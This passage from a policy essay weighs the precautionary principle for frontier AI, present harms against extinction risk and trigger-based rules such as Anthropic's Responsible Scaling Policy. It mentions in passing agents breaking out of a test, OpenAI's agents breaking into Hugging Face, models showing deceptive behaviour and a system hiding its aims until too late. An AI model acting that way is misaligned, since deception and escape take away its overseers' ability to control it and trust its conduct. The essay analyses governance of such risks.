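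The AI Futures Project is also criticizing its own interpretation of Narayanan and Kapoor, who, it acknowledges, never explicitly told policymakers to neglect speculative risks. By late 2026 the two were calling for much more protection against catastrophes, though not for efforts to prevent an AI takeover. The project's warning against mistaking uncertainty for safety is a stronger argument, because a risk whose odds are unknown could have high or low odds.

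There would still be a case for preparing if AI developed more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, and the forecasters infer that the two might expect transformative AI to be 50 to 100 years away. The forecasters reply that people now regret how earlier generations handled antibiotics, public debt and house building, although the consequences took decades to appear. These examples show that delay can be harmful, but people could see those problems developing and knew roughly what would help. The case for specific AI safeguards weakens the further away the systems are, because the safeguards may not suit them.

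The two sides are closer on policy measures than their titles suggest. Both support transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation, and the AI Futures Project describes its opponents as "maybe 75% allies". They disagree about costly restrictions, which the strong form of precaution supports.

### Precaution against precaution

Sunstein raises the most serious objection to that strong form, which is that it "leads in no direction at all". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both.

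A halt to frontier AI development might delay a treatment that would have saved lives. Licensing might concentrate power in the few companies able to obtain a licence, or in the officials who grant them. If only one country held back, a rival might gain a military advantage. *Radical Optionality* warns, in its discussion of precaution, that developers might also move to places with less oversight. Nobody can rule out any of these serious harms. A consistent supporter of the strong precautionary principle would therefore have to demand proof that the halt was safe, which nobody could provide either.

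Sunstein argues that people find the precautionary principle useful only because they look at some risks and ignore the rest. They notice losses more than missed gains, and they fear new technologies more than familiar dangers. Europe and the United States have each chosen which risks to be cautious about, and neither is more cautious in general. Europe has been stricter about hormones in beef, while the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood.

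The same psychology can also make people too relaxed about AI. Sunstein notes that people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody can remember an AI catastrophe. The public could therefore underrate an unprecedented danger. The psychology explains why people choose badly between risks, but it doesn't show which AI risks they have misjudged.

The legal scholar Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong principle is mainly a rule about the burden of proof. It requires companies to investigate the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt, but it doesn't demand the elimination of all risk or ignore trade-offs. Read this way, the principle is no longer paralysing, because the burden falls on the company rather than the regulator. But it then favours existing conditions over new products, even when those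 conditions include diseases that a new product might cure. Supporters of safety cases partly answer this by pointing out that developers know most about their systems and profit from releasing them. That is a good reason to make developers produce the evidence, but it doesn't settle how much risk a government should accept once it has that evidence.

Sunstein's objection therefore has little force against the first two rows of the table, since he accepts weak precaution, and reporting and testing delay very little. It is strongest against a ban.

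### Keeping precaution for catastrophes

Restricting the precautionary principle to the worst outcomes might let it guide decisions again. Sunstein (2006) himself does this in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposing one principle for irreversible harms and another for catastrophic ones. Under the first, regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Under the second, they should take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible.

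The second of these resembles maximin, the rule of picking the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Choice A brings either $100 or a bullet, and choice B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A sensible person who has no idea of the odds chooses B. But if A carried only a one in ten million chance of the bullet and B almost always meant the slap, A might be better.

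Gardiner, following the philosopher John Rawls, would use maximin only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe choice guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, so a regulator need not respond to every disaster someone can imagine.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson treats AI as a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin, a rule that considers only the worst outcomes. He was replying to an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, and he supported SB 1047 as a small step. However, he also grants that regulation could be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the benefits it would impede outweigh the harms. A government that makes this comparison is no longer using maximin.

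Frontier AI fits the first condition fairly well, because experts disagree widely about the odds, but it fits the second badly. Bengio and colleagues themselves call the opportunities "immense" and mention curing diseases, and a patient with an incurable illness cares a great deal about that gain. Sunstein lists the loss of such "miracles" among the serious problems with maximin, along with high costs and the danger that a precaution will create uncertain risks of its own.

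Whether AI fits the third condition depends on the alternatives. If the United States halts frontier development to avoid a loss of control while a rival continues, the rival's system could still escape control and cause extinction. The worst possible outcome is therefore the same whether or not the United States halts, so maximin gives no reason to halt. Halting might also give the rival military dominance.

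Now suppose every country able to build such a system halts, and inspectors can verify it. The worst outcome of halting might be a delay in medical progress, or an abuse of power by whoever enforces the agreement. The worst outcome of continuing is still extinction. Halting is then the better choice under maximin, if extinction is a realistic threat and worse than the abuse of power. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept that the threat is realistic, and someone who fears a permanent global tyranny may not accept that extinction is worse.

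The catastrophe-only version therefore avoids Sunstein's objection when the losses on the other side are serious but recoverable, though not when there is a realistic risk of irreversible catastrophe on both sides. Policymakers then have to judge which threat is more plausible or which outcome is worse, and judging plausibility already means roughly estimating probability. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) describe the two possible mistakes as failing to perceive a real existential risk and conjuring up an imaginary one. By protecting a government from the first mistake, maximin exposes it to the second.

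The objection is weaker against preparing to intervene later, because less is lost if the feared catastrophe is imaginary. A government could train inspectors, require developers to register frontier models and pass a law allowing it to halt a dangerous project, all without halting anything yet. Medical research would continue, and a rival would gain little. Bengio and colleagues want governments to build these capacities now. However, officials with the power to close down AI projects could abuse it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such powers to expand. The preparations are also useless if officials cannot tell when to act, or if they recognise the danger only after it has become irreversible.

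## The case for putting present harms first, and the evidence on distraction

Training inspectors for an emergency that may never come costs money now, and some critics would rather spend it on people whom AI has already hurt. They make four claims, which often appear together:

1. Present harms have victims whom a government can find and help, so they have a stronger claim on it.
2. Attention is scarce, and warnings of extinction use it up.
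3. The warnings serve the companies that build AI.
4. Fixing present harms builds institutions that can also deal with later ones.

A person can accept any of these claims and reject the rest. For instance, the warnings could serve AI companies' interests and still be correct. A job applicant whom a biased program rejected would deserve help even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

### Victims who can complain

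The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued for putting present harms first in a 2023 essay for *Scientific American*, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Someone who appears in a fake sexual image can say what happened, and a court can order a website to remove the image. The government can also follow up with victims to learn whether its remedy works, but nobody can check a remedy for loss of control over AI that way.

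Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) add an argument based on rights in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. The paper sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates how automated systems affect people. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but rejects a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities. It mainly criticizes longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. A longtermist can multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically endless number of future generations and get an expected loss larger than any present harm. Loi and colleagues object that this calculation overrides basic rights, because they think benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh those rights.

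CEPS's *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, makes a related complaint about discounting. Governments usually give a future cost less weight than a present one, partly because it may never arise. At a discount rate of 3% a year, damage a century from now counts for about 5% as much as the same damage today. CEPS says longtermists essentially set the rate at zero.

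These objections are stronger against longtermism than against the warnings governments now receive. The Anthropic staff who spoke out in September 2026 feared extinction within about a decade. At a 3% annual discount rate, damage ten years away still counts for about 74% of the same damage today, and most of the victims would be people already alive. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people means 10,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Loi and colleagues would reply that the 1% is a personal judgement rather than data, but that objection is to the estimate and applies whether the victims live now or later. Rights don't clearly favour putting present harms first either, because a government that lets a company expose people to a serious risk of death may also be failing to protect their rights.

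Putting identifiable victims first also favours people who can complain. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the debate about extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms captures what AI may do in poorer countries. It mentions the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered even before chatbots.

A modest version of the claim still holds. If two measures cost about the same, it makes sense to start with the one that addresses a harm with known victims, a known cause and a remedy officials can check. The exception is when the uncertain harm would be much larger, as people who fear a catastrophe think it would be.

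### Whose interests the warnings serve

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has argued that warnings about AI causing human extinction benefit the people who issue them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recounts remarks she made in June 2023. She saw talk of extinction as a diversion by the same people who had put large sums into AI companies, and she questioned the credibility of those who had switched from praising AI to warning about it.

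Loi and colleagues explain how this could work. A company loses nothing in the near term by worrying about superintelligence. The company's profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if AI kills everyone. Safety research makes the company look responsible, while a rule on biased or manipulative products would cost it money.

The warnings may also affect whom people treat as an expert. In October 2026 the science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complained that journalists had hardly questioned the Anthropic researchers' claims because they assumed that the people who build AI must understand it best. He quotes Bender's lament about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The complaint is fair, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an authority on how institutions would respond to it. But it is a reason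 to hear from more kinds of expert, some of whom might also be worried.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies gain much from talk of extinction, since telling the public that their product might end humanity invites regulation. They think ChatGPT explains the rush of investment better than such talk does. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, so both sides of this argument have a stake in it. The institute called for a pause in AI development in 2023, and AlgorithmWatch lists it among the influential organisations in AI policy.

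Whether a company gains from warnings about catastrophe depends on what they lead to. Voluntary safety research costs a large developer little. Licensing might even help it by keeping out smaller competitors, as Casado, who invests in AI companies, feared from the opposite political side. Liability for catastrophic damage would hurt the developer, and a ban would hurt it most. Casado fought SB 1047, so at least some investors didn't think concern about catastrophe was serving them.

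Some evidence suggests that people worried about long-term risk have gained access to legislators. Loi and colleagues report that in 2022 a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in the effective altruism movement, placed a fellow with the US senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. But this doesn't show what he would have done without the fellow, or that any measure on present harms failed as a result.

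### Testing the claim about attention

In a November 2026 interview, the management professor Ethan Mollick said he feared that if the panic is all about AI killing everyone, nobody will be able to discuss anything else (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). He said people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but that a thousand other things were already going to happen. He thinks AI is damaging schools, even though it could become a tutor for everyone, and he wants governments to encourage employers to use AI to support workers rather than replace them.

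Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this claim. They ran three online surveys of 10,800 people in total between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each survey, one group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

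Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The adjusted P-value shows how likely chance alone would be to produce a change that large, after correcting for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

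| What participants rated | Survey and scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
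| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, but did not become reliably less worried about present harms. In the first survey, they also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms. The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second survey, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third survey did not reproduce the drop, but it had no British participants, so it could not have detected an effect that occurred only in Britain. Hoes and Gilardi's title is firmer than their text, where they conclude that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction.

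The experiment also tests only part of what Mollick and others fear. Reading five headlines is very different from following the news for months. The survey drew attention to present harms by asking everyone about them, whereas a distracted public might never bring them up. It also measured ordinary people's opinions, not how policymakers spend their time. A minister could care about biased software as much as ever and still spend her limited time on superintelligence.

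Readers have drawn different conclusions from the study. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully treats it as evidence about individuals, which leaves open the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. Hoes herself said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

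### What governments have paid attention to

The best available count of government attention comes from Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They examined 684 US federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency guidance. For 24 kinds of risk, they counted how many documents mentioned the risk and how many of those described measures against it in detail. These are eight of the 24:

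| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
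| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Fear of AI pursuing its own goals does not dominate federal policy, since four times as many documents mention fraud and more than twice as many mention discrimination. Advocates for victims of discrimination have more reason to complain about the attention paid to dangerous capabilities and to weapons and cyberattacks, although cyberattacks are partly a present harm. Jobs, one of Mollick's main concerns, get as little attention as AI pursuing its own goals. If other concerns have displaced jobs in Washington, they are more likely to be security and competition than extinction.

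Present harms can also get attention without much focus on the sectors where they occur. Experts rated finance as extremely vulnerable to AI-enabled fraud and scams, yet only 20% of the documents that mention this risk also mention the finance sector.

These counts are rough. They include proposals that never became law. They also leave out general laws against fraud and discrimination, which apply to AI without naming it, and this omission makes protection against present harms look less extensive than it is. An AI model sorted the documents, after researchers compared several models with human reviewers on only six documents. The totals combine six years, so they cannot show whether present harms received less attention when warnings of extinction multiplied in 2023.

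American states have shown even less interest in loss of control. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read reports from the 18 state AI committees that had published them. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 61% of the reports and misinformation in 44%. Only 13%, or two or three reports, raised cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none discussed AI pursuing its own goals. Present harms competed for space mostly with AI's benefits, which the committees covered in more depth. Eleven of the 18 states gave economic growth as a reason for setting up their committee.

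Individual decisions support the same conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues note that the California governor who vetoed SB 1047 also signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, even though he issued it in autumn 2023, after months of warnings about extinction. The president of the European Commission mentioned extinction in a speech that year, but CEPS found no trace of it in the AI Act and concluded that alarmism had not swayed EU regulators. That conclusion doesn't fit the title of the CEPS commentary well. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risk made up about 3.5% of the news coverage it classified.

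One example does support the distraction claim. The second *International AI Safety Report* left bias and several other present harms to other assessments, which is harmless only if governments read those assessments as closely as they read the report.

Funding is harder to judge. Loi and colleagues point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work mainly on AI's present effects, without saying over how many years. The amounts cover different periods, and neither shows whether money for one cause would otherwise have gone to the other. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) asserts that talk of extinction has misallocated policy attention and funding, but supports this with figures on the industry's rising research costs, which do not cover public budgets.

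There is very little direct evidence on how legislators divide their time, or agencies their money, among kinds of AI risk. Nearly all the indirect evidence predates September 2026, when the warnings from Anthropic staff set off a much larger public argument. The evidence makes the distraction claim doubtful for 2023 to 2025, but nobody has yet tested it for the period after the warnings, which Mollick was complaining about.

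### Harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that present harms and existential risks may not be separate, although the dispute is framed as if they were. She calls the usual picture of existential risk decisive risk, in which an extremely capable system causes a catastrophe at one identifiable moment. In the standard thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips destroys everything else to make more of them. In what she calls accumulative risk, smaller harms interact and gradually weaken a society until it can no longer recover.

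Her "perfect storm" scenario combines harms such as manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, none of which would destroy a society alone. For example, fake videos might lead voters to distrust all news, while job losses split the country over whom to blame. A cyberattack on the power grid would then do more damage than before, because people would no longer believe official instructions and the government could not agree on a response.

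Other writers reached similar conclusions separately. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI could make other threats to humanity worse without becoming uncontrollable. Loi and colleagues describe a path from human rights violations to weaker democracy, then failed coordination, and finally a society that cannot deal with existential threats. They think people who worry about extinction neglect this path because it is harder to model.

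If accumulative risk is real, an official working on deepfakes or discrimination may also be reducing existential risk. But accumulative risk is also extrapolated. The individual harms are well documented, while the claim that they would combine into permanent collapse rests on a scenario. Many societies have recovered from propaganda, unemployment and corrupt government, sometimes from all three together. Loi and colleagues call their path about as plausible as catastrophe from misaligned AI, though they distrust such rough judgements of probability when longtermists make them. They acknowledge that their argument about neglected paths needs more empirical research.

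### Where the two aims compete

AlgorithmWatch hopes that dealing with today's AI will "leave behind institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives". How far that works depends on the policy:

| Policy | Effect on present harms | Effect on extrapolated risks |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to report serious AI incidents | Shows officials where AI is already hurting people | Reveals early failures, such as agents breaking out of a test |
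| Extra duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power | Small, because software that screens job applicants or borrowers usually falls far below the threshold | Applies to the most capable models, often before release |
| A duty to prevent discrimination by automated systems | Gives people a remedy when a system treats them unfairly | Small, though it gives regulators practice in auditing AI |

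Incident reporting serves both aims if the law defines an incident broadly. Officials will learn nothing about biased hiring if developers must report only events that kill many people or cause enormous losses, and a failure inside a developer's laboratory may go unrecorded if companies must report only customer complaints.

Institutions built to deal with present harms are only partly suited to longer-term risks. Auditing hiring software involves comparing how it treats different groups of applicants, while testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities may require knowledge of computer security or biology. A regulator that handles complaints also acts after the harm, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Still, regulators for both present harms and longer-term risks need legal powers to demand information from companies, and staff who understand AI.

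Those staff are scarce, so work on present harms and work on longer-term risks can compete for them. An agency might have 20 inspectors, with 8 handling incident reports and 12 handling discrimination, when a new law on frontier models requires 6 inspectors. If fear of catastrophe persuades the legislature to pay for 6 more, the existing work doesn't shrink. If the agency has to move 6 inspectors from discrimination instead, that work shrinks by half. People who make the distraction claim assume that total staffing is fixed, while their critics assume that it can grow. Both can be right in different countries and years.

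Technical work on present harms and on longer-term risks can also conflict. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the distraction argument, give the example of a developer that could work on removing biased and toxic material from its training data. That may help present users a lot without doing anything to stop a more capable system from escaping control. Rules on open-weight models create a sharper conflict, which a larger budget would not remove, because publishing a model's weights lets independent researchers examine it for bias but also makes it permanently available to anyone who wants to misuse it.

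## The case for rules that gather evidence or take effect at a trigger

A government could let developers publish a model's weights unless tests show that the model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, rather than decide now whether to allow publication for every future model. People who expect a model with that ability next year could support this rule, and so could people who think none will ever exist, because the ban would never apply if they are right.

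A trigger rule requires a stated safeguard once a stated capability or event appears. Someone has to run the tests and report the results, and governments can require that through process rules, which govern how developers work. Supporters see both kinds of rule as a way out of the evidence dilemma.

### Rules on how developers work

Casper and colleagues think a lack of evidence can justify delaying substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, but not process rules. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. The less a government knows, the more it gains from requiring developers to report, and if the danger turns out to be imaginary, they will mostly have done some unnecessary paperwork.

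The same reasoning applies to thresholds based on computing power, which critics rightly call a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A badly chosen threshold may keep a useful model off the market if it triggers a ban, but if it triggers only a duty to register, some companies fill in forms needlessly. Casper and colleagues consider that burden negligible, and they think cost and computing power may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models themselves.

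They propose 15 objectives, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Institutions | A public institute that studies risks, evaluates systems and recommends good practice |
| Documentation | Developers register frontier models and document their intended uses, risk assessments (their own and independent ones), plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security, computing power and shutdown procedures |
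| Accountability | Authorities see the full documents and the public sees redacted ones; courts can compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors |
| Risk-mitigation practices | Developers label AI-generated content and report serious incidents; the law protects whistleblowers |

By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and partly adopted five more. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada had fully adopted only the institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts compare developers' documents.

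Compulsory documentation could also change how companies behave. Lawyers commonly advise companies to be careful about recording dangers, because a record such as an engineer's email about a possible flaw could help an opponent win a lawsuit. A company can therefore be legally safer if it writes less down. If every developer has to document its risks, that advantage disappears, and a developer with weaker precautions than its competitors has to explain why.

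However, a process rule does not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. A developer could describe the danger accurately, file the report on time and release the model anyway. The prospect of lawsuits and public anger might deter it, but neither can remedy an irreversible catastrophe. A process rule can also become a substantive one. If officials may reject a risk assessment as inadequate and block the release, the developer in effect needs their approval.

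Process rules have support from people who disagree about stricter ones. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on how California should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, independent evaluation and a system for reporting harm. Five of its contributors had signed the 2024 statement that called for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy. The report counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, as well as observed harm, and calls for policies that produce more evidence.

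### What an early warning is worth

An example with invented numbers shows when it makes sense to gather evidence first. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 200, a strict rule that prevents it would cost 30, and a reporting rule would cost 1. The danger is real with probability p. If it is real, the reporting rule reveals it in time with probability q, and the government then adopts the strict rule. The expected cost of starting with the reporting rule is 1 + p × [30q + 200(1 − q)].

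| Policy | Expected cost if p = 0.1 | Expected cost if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule now | 30 | 30 |
| Nothing | 20 | 40 |
| Reporting rule first | 21 − 17q | 41 − 34q |
| Reporting rule first, with q = 0.8 | 7.4 | 13.8 |

When warnings are reliable, the reporting rule costs much less than the other options in both columns. At p = 0.1, the strict rule is never worth adopting immediately, because even doing nothing costs less. At p = 0.2, the strict rule costs less than reporting first once q falls below about 0.32. At p = 0.5, that threshold rises to about 0.84, so when the danger is more likely, warnings must be more reliable for reporting first to remain the cheaper choice.

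The value of q depends on how officials and legislators respond to the evidence, as well as on whether tests detect the danger. Suppose tests detect it with probability 0.8, officials accept the evidence with probability 0.8, and the legislature then acts in time with probability 0.5. Then q is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32. At p = 0.2, this makes gathering evidence first no better than adopting the strict rule immediately, even though the tests are fairly good.

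A trigger rule is meant to raise the last of these probabilities, the chance of acting in time. If the legislature has already passed a law that makes the strict rule take effect automatically, that chance might rise from 0.5 to 0.9. That would raise q to about 0.58 and lower the expected cost from 30 to about 21.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the value of keeping a choice open in a 1974 paper on environmental preservation. A society that builds on a wilderness cannot get it back, but one that waits can still build later. If people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, waiting has an extra value, which economists now call option value, even for a decision-maker who does not mind risk. In the example, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.8, being able to decide later reduces the loss by 12.6, from 20 for doing nothing to 7.4 for reporting first.

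Option value is a reason to avoid whichever step is harder to reverse. It favours withholding the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall them once they are released. But it also favours delaying a strict rule if that rule would permanently drive small developers out of business. The example does not account for irreversibility, assumes that a late rule works as well as an early one, and leaves out false alarms. If misleading reports led the government to adopt the strict rule in a fifth of the cases where the danger was not real, the expected cost at p = 0.1 would rise from 7.4 to 12.8, which is still less than that of either alternative.

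The case for gathering evidence first therefore depends mainly on whether warnings arrive in time. It is reasonable to expect timely warnings of AI-enabled fraud, which produces complaints every day, but less reasonable to expect them from a system that can hide its aims until it is too late to stop it.

### If-then commitments

Trigger rules for AI are often called if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Transformer pointed out that this closely resembles the blueprint in the 2024 statement on evidence-based policy. Holden Karnofsky helped develop if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president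 and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer of such a model then has to meet two conditions:

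1. It may offer the model only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice.
2. It must store the model's weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

The second condition is necessary because anyone with the weights can remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that could not meet both conditions would not be allowed to release the model or even keep it. It would probably have to pause development when warning signs appeared, before the model reached the trigger.

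A developer with less capable models has to do little more than run the tests. The commitment also sets a deadline, so a developer that expects to reach the trigger in two years knows roughly when its safeguards have to be ready. A later paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), proposed six capabilities that could deserve this sort of advance preparation.

If-then commitments do not suit every risk. Karnofsky thinks harms that build up through many smaller incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and that governments may do better to respond to them as they appear. These commitments are therefore less useful against the gradual weakening of a society than against a single catastrophe, and they do little about most present harms.

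Anthropic published the first company framework based on the idea in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies had similar ones by March 2026. The early frameworks varied in strictness. As of September 2024, OpenAI's barred the company from releasing a model whose risk it still rated "high" after adding safeguards, and from continuing to develop one it still rated "critical". Google DeepMind's listed dangerous capabilities but left the company to choose the safeguards case by case. Laws such as California's SB 53 now require large developers to publish frameworks.

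### Who sets the trigger

Companies mostly wrote their own triggers, and they can rewrite them. For example, one of Anthropic's triggers concerns AI that speeds up AI research, since that could make other dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. The trigger originally had two levels. The lower one was a model that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one was a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the lower level and redefined the higher one as a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

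In April, Anthropic explained that its trigger referred to progress in AI capabilities rather than the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, changed the definition again. Models now reach the trigger if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The trigger does not apply if AI tools only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic describes the trigger as difficult to define in practice.

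Anthropic explains each change and publishes a log of them. But the company that would pay for the safeguards also decides what the trigger means, and it can revise the definition as its models get closer to meeting it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or makes the trigger harder to reach.

A list of triggers may also omit risks that turn out to matter. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's February 2026 policy no longer mentions cyber operations, which the company had previously assessed without making them a formal category. Anthropic gave no reason for the change. A few months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack was not a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense, but it involved a capability the policy had stopped mentioning. Karnofsky had warned that the triggers chosen at the time might later look irrelevant, though he expected some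 safeguards, such as protecting model weights, to help against unforeseen dangers.

Governments could set the triggers instead. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggests letting the AI safety institutes of several countries decide when AI has come too close to loss of control. One reader objected that this puts off the crucial details. Legislatures often leave technical thresholds to specialist agencies, so the objection does not rule out a national law. It is more serious for a treaty, because each country would have to accept a decision that might stop its own companies but not those of a rival country.

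Companies can easily explain away vague triggers. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines conditions that somebody might have written in 2020, such as an AI showing what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It claims that models have met or nearly met all of them and concludes that companies should pause. The argument relies on hindsight, since the conditions were chosen after the behaviour had appeared. But the wording would have caused trouble in a real commitment too. What looks like deceptive behaviour could be anything from a contrived laboratory result to a serious threat, so a company could always have said that what it saw did not count.

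### Knowing when a model has reached the trigger

For biological weapons, the ideal test would be to give amateurs a model and basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group working without the model. Nobody could run that experiment safely, and studies that substitute a harmless organism are slow and expensive. When Karnofsky wrote in 2024, most tests only asked models questions about chemistry or biology.

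A model that cannot answer the questions on an easy test is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, so failing the test can show that the model is not dangerous. Passing does not show that it is dangerous, because guiding someone through laboratory work is much harder than answering questions, so these tests became less useful once models began to pass them.

In a post explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests. The company can no longer use these tests to argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results do not show that the risk is high either, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

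The same difficulty arises with the automation of AI research. In the version history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the trigger for this capability. But it said that a model having reached the trigger was becoming harder to rule out, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

Anthropic says that when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it added the safeguards anyway. This is sensible for a company that cannot rule out a danger, but a government needs a stronger case before it imposes an expensive safeguard on a whole industry. Anthropic admits that its uncertainty made a weak case for wider action.

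Karnofsky suggests leaving a margin, so that safeguards become due when a capability seems near. This only helps if someone can measure how near it is. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold margin for further scaling of its models, but the company dropped the figure in October 2024 because its methods could not reliably predict how far a model was from a threshold.

Ambiguous tests also make it easier for a company to reach the answer it prefers. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one of the company's higher thresholds, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Independent testers would reduce the problem if the company could not choose or dismiss them.

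### Anthropic's change to its pause pledge

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to pause. In 2023, the only exception was for an extreme emergency. A second exception, added in October 2024, meant Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

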